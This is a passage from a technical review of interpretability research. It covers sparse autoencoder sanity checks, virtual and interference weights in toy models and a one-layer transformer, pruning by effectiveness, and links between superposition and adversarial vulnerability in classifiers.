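They interpret the plateau as evidence that F measures the network's own structure. The plateau does show that the number of latents stops determining the result once the penalty is strong enough. But it could be at the wrong value, since a strong penalty can also stop the autoencoder from finding weak features. The task is also very small. Shi and colleagues report that in transcoders trained on a language model with about 67 million parameters, the number of active latents grew with the dictionary size across both sizes tested. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but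 predict a layer's output from its input. Counting active latents gives rare ones full weight, so F might still have levelled off.

### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether autoencoders need learned directions to score well. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In some, they fixed the decoder directions at random values or kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. In others, they fixed the encoder. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder with about 160 active latents per token.

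| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Directions fixed, random with the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In a separate test, a language model described each latent and then predicted when it would activate. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for directions kept near their starting values and 90 percent for fully trained ones.

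Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they say that the constrained autoencoders match the fully trained ones. Over two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better causal editing in 20. Fixed random directions also did much worse than trained ones in a separate test by Makelov and colleagues, which required controlling a specific behaviour of GPT-2 with a few latents. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a high score on the common tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has done so.

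This is a serious problem for measures of overlap. Uniformly random directions have random cosines by construction, yet a dictionary that uses them scores only 0.05 lower on concept detection than a fully trained one. Cosines from a dictionary that passes such tests may reflect its initial directions. The looser constraint does let latents move substantially, since two that start at right angles can move to within 16 degrees of each other.

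F uses activations instead of directions, but random directions can distort it too. If the autoencoder reconstructs each feature from its own set of ten equally active random latents, F is ten times too high. A researcher can check for this by computing F for an autoencoder with fixed random directions. If the result is close to F for the trained autoencoder, F probably reflects the size and sparsity of the dictionary more than the features.

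### Tests with known features

Synthetic data allow a direct test, because researchers choose the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time, and trained autoencoders with the same number of latents as features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

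When all features were equally frequent, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

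These features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide more realistic data in *SynthSAEBench*, with correlated features and hierarchies of general and specific features. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an autoencoder that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of autoencoder on it and measured the mean maximum cosine between true and learned directions, which would be about 0.15 for random directions.

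| Autoencoder | Explained variance, 20 active | Cosine with true directions, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Cosine with true directions, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same share of the variance, but TopK's directions have a cosine of 0.64 with the true ones, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK's. TopK's advantage may not extend to real networks, because on Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with fixed random parts were again competitive with fully trained ones.

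*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used the same synthetic data to test the benchmarks themselves. It compared 35 trained autoencoders with deliberately damaged ones and with an "oracle" that had 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. Shi and colleagues reported that one common benchmark score ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The average cosine between learned directions and their matching true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The number of active latents that gave the best directions differed from the number that gave the best activations, so the best dictionary for measuring cosines may not be the best for computing F.

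Errors of this size greatly change the measured overlap. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.7 with its true direction and the errors are random, two features with a true cosine of 0.5 have a measured cosine of about 0.7² × 0.5 = 0.25. If the estimates instead share the same error, the measured cosine is about 0.25 + (1 − 0.7²) = 0.76.

### Why good reconstruction does not identify the directions

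Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations perfectly but differ in F and in the cosines between their latents. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions, and each input contains the first, the second or both, with equal probability. A dictionary with one latent per feature has no reconstruction error, an F of 2 and a maximum cosine of 0. Adding a third latent for the combination, with direction (w_1 + w_2)/√2, also gives no error if the other two are inactive when both features are present. The average sum of activations drops from 1.33 to 1.14, so the training loss is lower with three latents. However, F rises to 2.96 and each latent's maximum cosine with another latent rises to 0.71.

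A large dictionary can reconstruct a substantial part of a vector even if its directions are random. In 2,304 dimensions, each of 73,728 random directions has only a small cosine with any given vector. But the 160 that fit best, with their strengths adjusted, together account for about 43 percent of the squared length of a vector with no structure. The autoencoder with uniformly random directions also explained 43 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations. The two figures match partly by luck, because real activations have structure and an encoder cannot choose the best directions for each input.

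Sparsity narrows down the possible dictionaries only under further assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that particular methods recover the true directions, but each proof assumes a specific model of how the data arise. Nobody knows whether those assumptions hold for a trained network.

### Controls for a measurement

No single check covers all these errors.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
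|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | A difference caused by chance in training one autoencoder | Errors that every run makes, such as absorption |
| Several dictionary sizes | A count that depends mainly on the number of latents | A plateau at the wrong value |
| Random directions | Overlaps or scores that any large dictionary would give | Errors in directions that did change during training |
| An untrained network | Results that come from the input data or the architecture | Errors specific to the trained network |
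| Matched reconstruction quality | A lower count because the autoencoder missed more of one network's activations | Different missing features behind the same total error |

The seeds have to be independent. Shi and colleagues describe one type of autoencoder that seemed stable across runs only because every run started from the same directions.

Comparison with an untrained network can show that an autoencoder has captured something the trained network learned. In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, while dictionaries from an untrained model of the same design scored 0.01. An untrained network also produces activations that an autoencoder can divide among latents, so the relevant figure for F would be the difference between its values in the trained and untrained networks.

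### Comparing networks under identical settings

Bereska and colleagues defend F as a way to compare networks under identical settings. This defence holds when the autoencoder's errors are the same for both networks. For example, if the autoencoder splits every feature into three equal latents in each network, both values of F triple and their ratio doesn't change.

The defence fails when a difference between the networks changes the errors, as a difference in the size of their activations does.

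The same dictionary size can also suit one network but not the other. Suppose one layer has 100 equally used features, another has 400, and both get dictionaries of 200 latents. F cannot exceed 200 for the second layer. If the autoencoder splits each feature of the first layer in two, F is 200 for that layer too, so F can be the same for both layers even though one has four times as many features.

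Superposition itself can make the features harder to recover. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses k ln(n/k) as a rough minimum for the number of neurons needed to recover n features when k are present at once. In the paper's simulations, recovery was nearly perfect above this threshold and got worse below it. With 1,000 features, the threshold is 46 neurons if 10 features are present at once and 78 if 20 are. If a change in training raised the number present at once from 10 to 20 in a layer of 64 neurons, the autoencoder could start to miss features, and F might fall even though the network still represented all of them.

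Scaling the activations to match and repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes and penalties would reveal many of these problems. We can conclude little about the networks if their ranking reverses when these settings change. A consistent ranking is better evidence, but it can still be wrong if the autoencoder misses more features in the more crowded network at every setting. Synthetic data with the same number of neurons and different numbers of known features can show whether F still rises when the layer becomes that crowded.

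## Measuring interference by its effect on a model's output

To find out whether interference changes a model's predictions, researchers examine the weights that connect features and record how the output changes when they remove one of those weights. Overlaps between features and counts of effective features don't show this, because they describe only the representation.

### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on another. Suppose an upstream feature j writes to the activations along w_j, a downstream feature i reads along v_i, and B is the product of the weight matrices between them. The virtual weight from j to i is then v_i^T B w_j. With no weight matrices in between, this is v_i · w_j, so the matrix V^T W from the earlier sections is a table of virtual weights.

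Shi and colleagues explain that overlap contaminates these numbers, because reading B along one feature's direction also picks up connections that belong to other features. Suppose two successive layers each represent five features as a pentagon of unit directions with tied readouts. The network needs only one connection, of strength 1, from upstream feature 1 to downstream feature 1. The matrix B = u_1 w_1^T provides it, where w_1 and u_1 are the upstream and downstream directions of feature 1. The virtual weight from upstream feature j to downstream feature i is (u_i · u_1)(w_1 · w_j), and none of the 25 weights is zero. The weight is −0.81 from upstream feature 1 to downstream feature 3 and 0.65 from upstream feature 3 to downstream feature 3, although the network needs neither connection.

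Better directions can't always prevent interference. Suppose a network has to copy each of d features through m dimensions at full strength. The ideal matrix of virtual weights is the d-by-d identity, which has rank d, but the actual matrix has rank at most m. The lower bound on total squared overlap therefore holds for untied weights too. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the squares of the off-diagonal entries, which are the unwanted weights, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this bound is 400, so the unwanted weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

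A narrow layer doesn't cause this problem if the connections the network needs have low rank. If each of 1,000 tokens has to raise the scores of the same 1,000 other tokens by the same amount, the matrix of connections has rank 1, and a layer with a single dimension can implement it exactly.

Interference weights are the virtual weights that arise from this sharing and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

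### Anthropic's toy model

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights by reinterpreting the toy model of Elhage and colleagues as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. They used 20 dimensions for 100 features, each present on 2 percent of inputs, and stopped training early because the result looked more like a real model. They trained a second model from a different random seed and plotted the two sets of virtual weights against each other. The copying weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After full training, the interference weights had more structure but still differed between the two models.

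Bricken and colleagues had seen similar patterns in a one-layer language model, in the weights from autoencoder latents to output tokens. For some latents, though, the useful weights and the apparent interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, in which a narrow network approximates a larger circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax + v), approximated by y' = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b).

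The vector x holds 128 feature values, each nonzero on 30 percent of inputs, and W_down compresses them into 16 dimensions. The matrix A is the intended circuit. It has eight 16-by-16 blocks, where about a tenth of the entries are nonzero, with values between 0 and 1. Every entry of v is −0.1. On average, A has about 205 nonzero entries, while U = W_up W_down has 16,384 virtual weights. Only about one virtual weight in 80 therefore belongs to the intended circuit, and size no longer distinguishes these weights from the rest.

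Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight matrix and an ideal one, roughly the weights that training would produce if it could adjust every virtual weight separately. The second uses the change in loss, ΔL(U_ij), from setting a single observed weight to zero. A weight is real if removing it raises the loss and interference if it doesn't.

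These definitions can give different results. In the earlier pentagon with a squared length of 1.45, each feature's weight to itself is 1.45, which compensates for the negative offset. A model with separate weights could use a weight of 1 and no offset. The extra 0.45 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second. The first definition is also harder to apply in practice, because a model with separate weights has more capacity and may learn connections that the narrow model never represented.

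Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, summarise the toy-model result as showing that a weight's effect on the loss (ΔL) predicts whether it belongs to the intended circuit. The evidence is a set of plots, with no error rate. Olah and colleagues also run a precision-recall test, but it defines real weights as those with ΔL above 0.0001, so it measures how well quantities that are easier to compute predict ΔL, not how well ΔL predicts A. They describe the note as very preliminary.

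The researchers wanted measures that take less computation than removing virtual weights one by one, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Their dictionaries for language models already have tens of millions of features, and they worry that they may eventually need billions. Ten million features on each side of a connection give 10^14 virtual weights.

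### Measures based on co-activation

A large virtual weight does nothing if its source and target are never active together. Two cheap measures therefore multiply each weight by a statistic of how the two activations occur in data. Writing x_j for the source's activation and y_i for the target's, expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = E[1(y_i > 0) x_j] · U_ij,

where 1(y_i > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The target-weighted form (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active:

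TWERA_ij = (E[y_i x_j] / E[y_i]) · U_ij.

Suppose a source feature is active with value 1 on 1 percent of inputs and has virtual weights to two target features, each active with value 2 on 1 percent of inputs. The weight to the first target is 0.9, but the source and target are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both 0. The weight to the second target is 0.2, but that target is active on half of the inputs where the source is active. Its ERA is 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, and its TWERA is (0.01/0.02) × 0.2 = 0.1.

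Both measures miss inhibition. If a strong negative weight keeps its target off whenever the source is active, the two are never active together, so the weight scores 0 even though removing it would switch the target on. A high score also doesn't mean that the weight improves predictions, since a harmful connection can act often.

Turner and colleagues say that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, connect features that never activated together in millions of tokens. This suggests interference, though a connection that matters only on rare inputs would look the same. The toy models also give a reason to expect large weights between such features. When Olah and colleagues used two sets of features that never occur together, the weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set and included very large negative values.

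Olah and colleagues compared ERA, TWERA, weight size and co-activation frequency as predictors of ΔL. They argue that recall is a poor criterion because it treats missing a crucial weight the same as missing a marginal one. They found the low-compute measures much more promising when they summed the ΔL of the selected weights instead of counting the weights.

### Effects of removing several weights

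That sum still treats each weight separately. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object that removing single weights ignores interactions between them. For example, suppose two features always occur together with value 1 and have virtual weights of 1 and −1 to a linear output that should be 0. Removing either weight raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so both count as real, even though removing both leaves the error at 0.

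They retrained the harder toy model with W_down frozen, which reproduced the original patterns most reliably. They then ranked the virtual weights in several ways and measured the loss with only the top-ranked ones kept. Their own method trains a ranking by gradient descent to keep the loss low however many of the top weights remain. Both this ranking and one based on gradients did much better than ERA and TWERA.

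With the learned ranking, some pruned models had a lower loss than what the paper calls the "true model". That term must refer to the unpruned network, because the circuit that generated the data has a loss of zero. Removing interference can therefore improve predictions, at least in a toy model.

The learned ranking has an advantage in this test because it was trained to minimize the loss after pruning. A gradient-based method was better at recovering the nonzero entries of A, so the ranking that gives the lowest loss isn't the one that best identifies the intended circuit. A pruned model that outperforms the original also computes a different function. Turner and colleagues mention a related warning from work on models trained to have few nonzero weights, where small, readable circuits did not accurately describe the model's computation.

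### Expanding a one-layer transformer

Nobody knows a language model's intended circuit, so its virtual weights can't be compared with that circuit. Turner and colleagues instead trained a transformer small enough for them to measure on real text what effects its weights have. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, totalling 2.9 million parameters. It uses a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of 1,024 positions. They left out the normalisation that most transformers use, so that each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

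They replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and expanded every product of matrices into virtual weights, which fall into six families. In the table, "tokens" includes the 1,024 positions, making 5,120 inputs in total, and "logits" are the scores for the next token.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
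| Tokens to transcoder features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Tokens through attention to logits | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Tokens through attention to features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens to attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights. It gives exactly the same outputs as the original because the researchers add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce at each token. They can remove one virtual weight from the expanded model without changing the others. No change to the original parameters could do this, because all the virtual weights depend on the same 2.9 million parameters, and changing one parameter changes many virtual weights at once.

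### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and a the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits. Effectiveness is

fisher(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the entries of a when each counts in proportion to its probability. This is a second-order estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, in nats. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it simplifies to

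fisher(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)].

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is the same quantity as ΔL in the toy model, and is positive for a weight that improves predictions. For a weight to logit j it has the exact form

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^{−sw})) + sw · 1(j = t)],

where t is the token that actually comes next. The first term is negative for a positive weight, because raising one token's score takes probability from all the others. The second term is the gain when the promoted token is correct.

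The following examples give both measures per occurrence of the source, with s = 1.

| Weight | Model's probability for the token | How often the token follows | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | never | 0.002 | −0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.026 | −0.026 |

The weight of 2 is four times as large as the others but changes the predictions much less, because its target remains improbable. The two weights of 0.5 are equally effective, but one is helpful and the other is harmful, because the model overestimates the probability of the harmful weight's target. If the model's probabilities were correct in every context, no weight could be harmful, because helpfulness would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

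For a weight into a transcoder feature, effectiveness depends on how much the feature's activation changes without the weight. Turner and colleagues recompute the activation instead of assuming that an inactive feature stays inactive. Suppose a feature is active only when its input is above 1, and its input is 0.5 because a token contributes −2. Without that contribution, the input would be 2.5 and the feature would be active. This inhibitory weight would have an ERA score of 0, but its effectiveness would include the change of 2.5.

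Turner and colleagues consider this an improvement but play down its importance. Effectiveness agrees closely with a version of expected attribution that they adapted to handle inhibition the same way.

### A weight from "IN" to "utions"

The main example concerns the word ACETYLCHOLINE in a capitalised paper title. After the token "IN", the model has to predict "E". Its logits are the sum of contributions from three paths: the direct path from the current token and position, the path through attention, and the path through the neurons. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the neurons to "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so the sum favours "E".

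The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The term for a correct prediction in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and the weight increases the loss whenever it has any effect. If training could adjust this weight independently of the others, each occurrence of "IN" would push it down. Turner and colleagues conclude that the weight is large because it shares the residual stream with other weights.

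The harm is small because competing paths keep "utions" improbable after "IN". The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised continuations that are easy to pronounce after "IN".

This example is convincing partly because both ends of the connection are vocabulary items rather than estimated features, so transcoder errors cannot have created that connection. But the narrow residual stream may not be the only cause. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so further training might have reduced some harmful weights. Repeating the measurement after longer training and with a wider residual stream would help separate the two explanations.

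### Size, effectiveness and helpfulness compared

Across the weights from "IN" to the logits, size is only weakly related to helpfulness. The sizes are roughly normally distributed, with a median about a third of the maximum, so many weights look nearly as important as the largest. Effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, and its median is 10,000 times smaller than its maximum. There is still no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any threshold separating them is a judgment call.

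The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to how helpful it is. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the most effective weights are still harmful.

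Large weights can also cancel one another. One feature responds to newlines in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The positions also affect the feature through attention, and this second contribution almost exactly cancels the first. Across contexts, the slope between the two contributions is −0.993, and their sum never exceeds about 30 percent of what the feature needs to activate. The effectiveness measure instead highlights negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies the evidence that the text is code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to spaces that receive similar evidence.

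To compare the six families, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights, oversampling the extremes of effectiveness, and measured how helpful each was over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the top ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

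We would expect training to produce this pattern. A harmful weight with a large effect creates a strong gradient against itself, so training usually corrects it. If the effect is small, correcting the weight can do more harm than good by disturbing other weights. This also explains how a single feature can have harmful weights near the top of its own list while the top of the whole family's list contains none.

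### Pruning by effectiveness

If interference weights could be removed, the remaining weights might form a circuit that people can understand. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to score the weights.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
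| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

The full model's test loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 nats lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. Removing 70 percent of the weights loses about 0.2 percent of that improvement, and removing 85 percent loses about 1.4 percent. Removing weights by size was much worse at every level.

Pruning 85 percent of the weights still leaves 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. With only 1 percent left, which is close to the original number, the model performs badly.

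A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 percent had no effect. Tens of percent still had positive helpfulness when counting only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. However, keeping an estimated 2.4 percent of the weights, or about 8 million, would preserve 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 percent would preserve 99 percent.

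The same sample allows a rough estimate of the total harm from harmful weights. Its positive values add up to 0.000144 nats and its negative ones to 0.0000112. Scaling these sums to all 331 million weights gives about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. The difference of 5.7 nats is more than the 4.94 nats the model gains, so the total effect isn't the sum of the single-weight effects. One reason is that a path through a transcoder feature uses two weights, and removing either one breaks the whole path. Measurement noise also inflates both sums, and a few large weights can dominate them. The true gain from removing every harmful weight at once could therefore be well below 0.5 nats.

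### Dependence on the chosen features

The number of helpful weights depends on which components they connect. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. If the components are tokens, expressing this rule takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two features and 1,000 out of the second.

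Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would make their model sparser, and that removing interference in the current basis will not be enough. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. More than a third of the virtual weights begin or end at a transcoder feature, so the usual failures of learned dictionaries affect them directly. The part of the neurons' output that the transcoder misses has no score.

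Using neurons directly would avoid the transcoder's errors if the neurons were interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a contested claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job. Even if this is right, interference weights would remain. Neurons in successive layers communicate through a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their virtual weights would still share dimensions.

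### Data, computation and larger models

Effectiveness takes relatively little compute to calculate for weights that target the logits. The expectation E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)] does not contain w, so Turner and colleagues can accumulate it for every pair in a single pass over the data, then multiply by w²/2. They used about 537 million tokens. For weights that target features, they have to recompute activations, but only where the source is active. For attention scores, they also need approximations, such as treating repeated uses of a token as independent.

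Measuring helpfulness requires much more data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. For a small weight and a model with accurate probabilities, the source must occur roughly 15/(w² p_j(1 − p_j)) times before a 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 needs about 300 occurrences, while a weight of 0.01 to a token with probability 0.001 needs about 150 million. Most of the weights an analyst would like to discard are weak, so it is hardest to establish whether they help or hurt.

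Neither measure extends easily to a large model. With ten million features on each side, storing one four-byte number per pair takes about 400 terabytes. Normalisation and additional layers also complicate the calculation, because a weight's effect on the output then depends on all the computation that follows. Turner and colleagues say their measures may still be useful for direct effects on the logits in other models. For other connections, they recommend developing scalable substitutes such as ERA and TWERA.

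Olah and colleagues suggest computing the measures that take a lot of compute for a small number of weights in a large model, and using the results to test the measures that take little. This would show how often a low-compute measure gives a harmful weight a high score, and nobody would have to score the whole model. The sample would have to include many of the highest-ranked weights, as the sample of 1,111 did, because a random one would contain few weights that matter.

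Some features in larger models may be readable without such filtering. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) interprets latents in Gemma-2-9B from their weights alone and checks the predicted effects by removing the latents. Its examples passed three weight-based tests, so they show that the approach can work for selected latents, as it did for the Chinese feature in the one-layer model. They don't show how many other latents have large weights caused by interference.

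## What the measures have found about training, robustness and forgetting

Interference that does little harm on ordinary inputs may do much more on inputs chosen to exploit it. Researchers have therefore used these measures to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often in ways people can't see, so that a network gives the wrong answer.

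### How overlap could help an attacker

Suppose an attacker changes the value of each feature j by a small amount δ_j. Before any ReLU, the reading of feature i changes by

Σ_j (w_i · w_j) δ_j,

so every feature that overlaps with feature i gives the attacker another way to move its reading. If the length of the whole change is limited to ε, the best attack makes δ proportional to row i of the Gram matrix. For directions of length one, this moves the reading by ε√(1 + s_i), where s_i is the feature's squared overlap with all the others. The reading moves by ε if the directions are orthogonal, by 1.58ε in the pentagon, and by 2.83ε in a tight frame with eight features per dimension.

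Elhage and colleagues calculated attacks on individual features of their toy model, allowing changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable, and the increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

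### Attacks on classifiers with known directions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) treats each class of a classifier as a feature, which avoids the problem of unknown features. The final layer scores each class by the inner product of the activations with that class's readout direction, so the researchers can take the directions straight from the weights.

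In their synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the input through a bottleneck, h = Wx, and scores class c as v_c · h. The small change that most increases the score of class b relative to class a is then

δ ∝ W^T(v_b − v_a).

For example, suppose each of five classes has one input, which gives the evidence for that class, and the input and readout directions both form the pentagon. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 changes the five inputs in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the inputs for classes 3 and 5, even though the attack targets neither class. If the input for class 1 is 0.6 and the rest are zero, a change of length 0.22 makes the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal. The input for class 1 is then still 0.52 and the largest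 of the others is 0.13, so class 1 is still the correct answer. With orthogonal directions, the best attack would change only the first two inputs, and the prediction would switch only when the correct answer changed.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks this formula gives with those found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input to increase the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. But the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, including one without overlap, so the agreement mostly shows that PGD finds good attacks.

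Shi and colleagues summarise two other results that are better evidence for the role of overlap. When the bottleneck was as wide as the number of classes, the learned directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attacks failed. Attacks also transferred better between separately trained models when the models had similar Gram matrices. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5 to 98 percent as correlations in the inputs pushed the models towards the same arrangement.

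Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on image datasets such as CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck before the final layer. As the bottleneck narrowed, the attacks matched the overlaps between classes more closely. According to Shi and colleagues, however, resistance to attack was low and roughly the same at every width. The overlaps in the final layer therefore helped predict the form of an attack but were little help in predicting how vulnerable the network was. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

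### Adversarial training in toy models and ResNet18

If superposition causes much of a network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks, training the network on attacked inputs should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy models with 100 known features and 20 dimensions. They measured superposition by the Frobenius ratio ‖W‖_F²/m.

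Gorton and Lewis first trained 30 models without attacks, varying how often features were present. For attacks calculated the way Elhage and colleagues calculated theirs, vulnerability and the Frobenius ratio had a correlation of about 0.99. For gradient-based attacks, vulnerability also generally rose with the ratio but dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs. They do not explain the dip. It may occur because features in antipodal pairs overlap only negatively. A ReLU largely filters out negative overlap, but the Frobenius ratio counts it the same as positive overlap.

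At a given sparsity, new models trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had a lower Frobenius ratio than ordinary models and were harder to attack. In one comparison, the average off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Both measures depend on the lengths of the directions as well as the angles between them. Shortening every direction to 84 percent of its length would reduce the ratio and every entry of the Gram matrix by about 30 percent without changing any angle. Gorton and Lewis describe the arrangements of the robust and ordinary models as "strikingly similar", which would fit such a shortening. The tied readout limits how far training can shorten the directions, so shortening may not explain the whole effect. Cosine similarities or capacities would show whether the directions had moved apart.

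For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. The true features were unknown, so they trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for more robust networks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition.

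One alternative explanation is that fewer features are active on each image. Suppose two layers each represent 100 orthogonal features, but an input activates 30 of them in one layer and five in the other. An autoencoder limited to eight active latents will reconstruct the second layer much better, even though the features don't overlap in either layer. Gorton and Lewis standardise the activations, which rules out a simple difference in scale.

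Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 latents to 351 for PGD attacks, but only to 128 for an attack that took a single gradient step. The PGD increase would be expected if the attacks worked through many overlapping features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more latents for any unusual activation vector.

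### Adversarial training and effective features

Bereska and colleagues got more mixed results with F, their count of effective features. They trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of the attacks used in training, the number of classes and the networks' width. The features were unknown, so they trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with four latents per neuron and a sparsity penalty of 0.1.

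The table shows how adversarial training changed the number of effective features relative to ordinary training.

| Setting | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Increase, up to double |
| Three classes | Increase with weak attacks, then decrease with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Decrease of up to 60 percent |
| One-layer networks with 8 units or filters | Decrease on every task |
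| One-layer MLPs with 512 units and CNNs with 64 filters | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Decrease of up to half |
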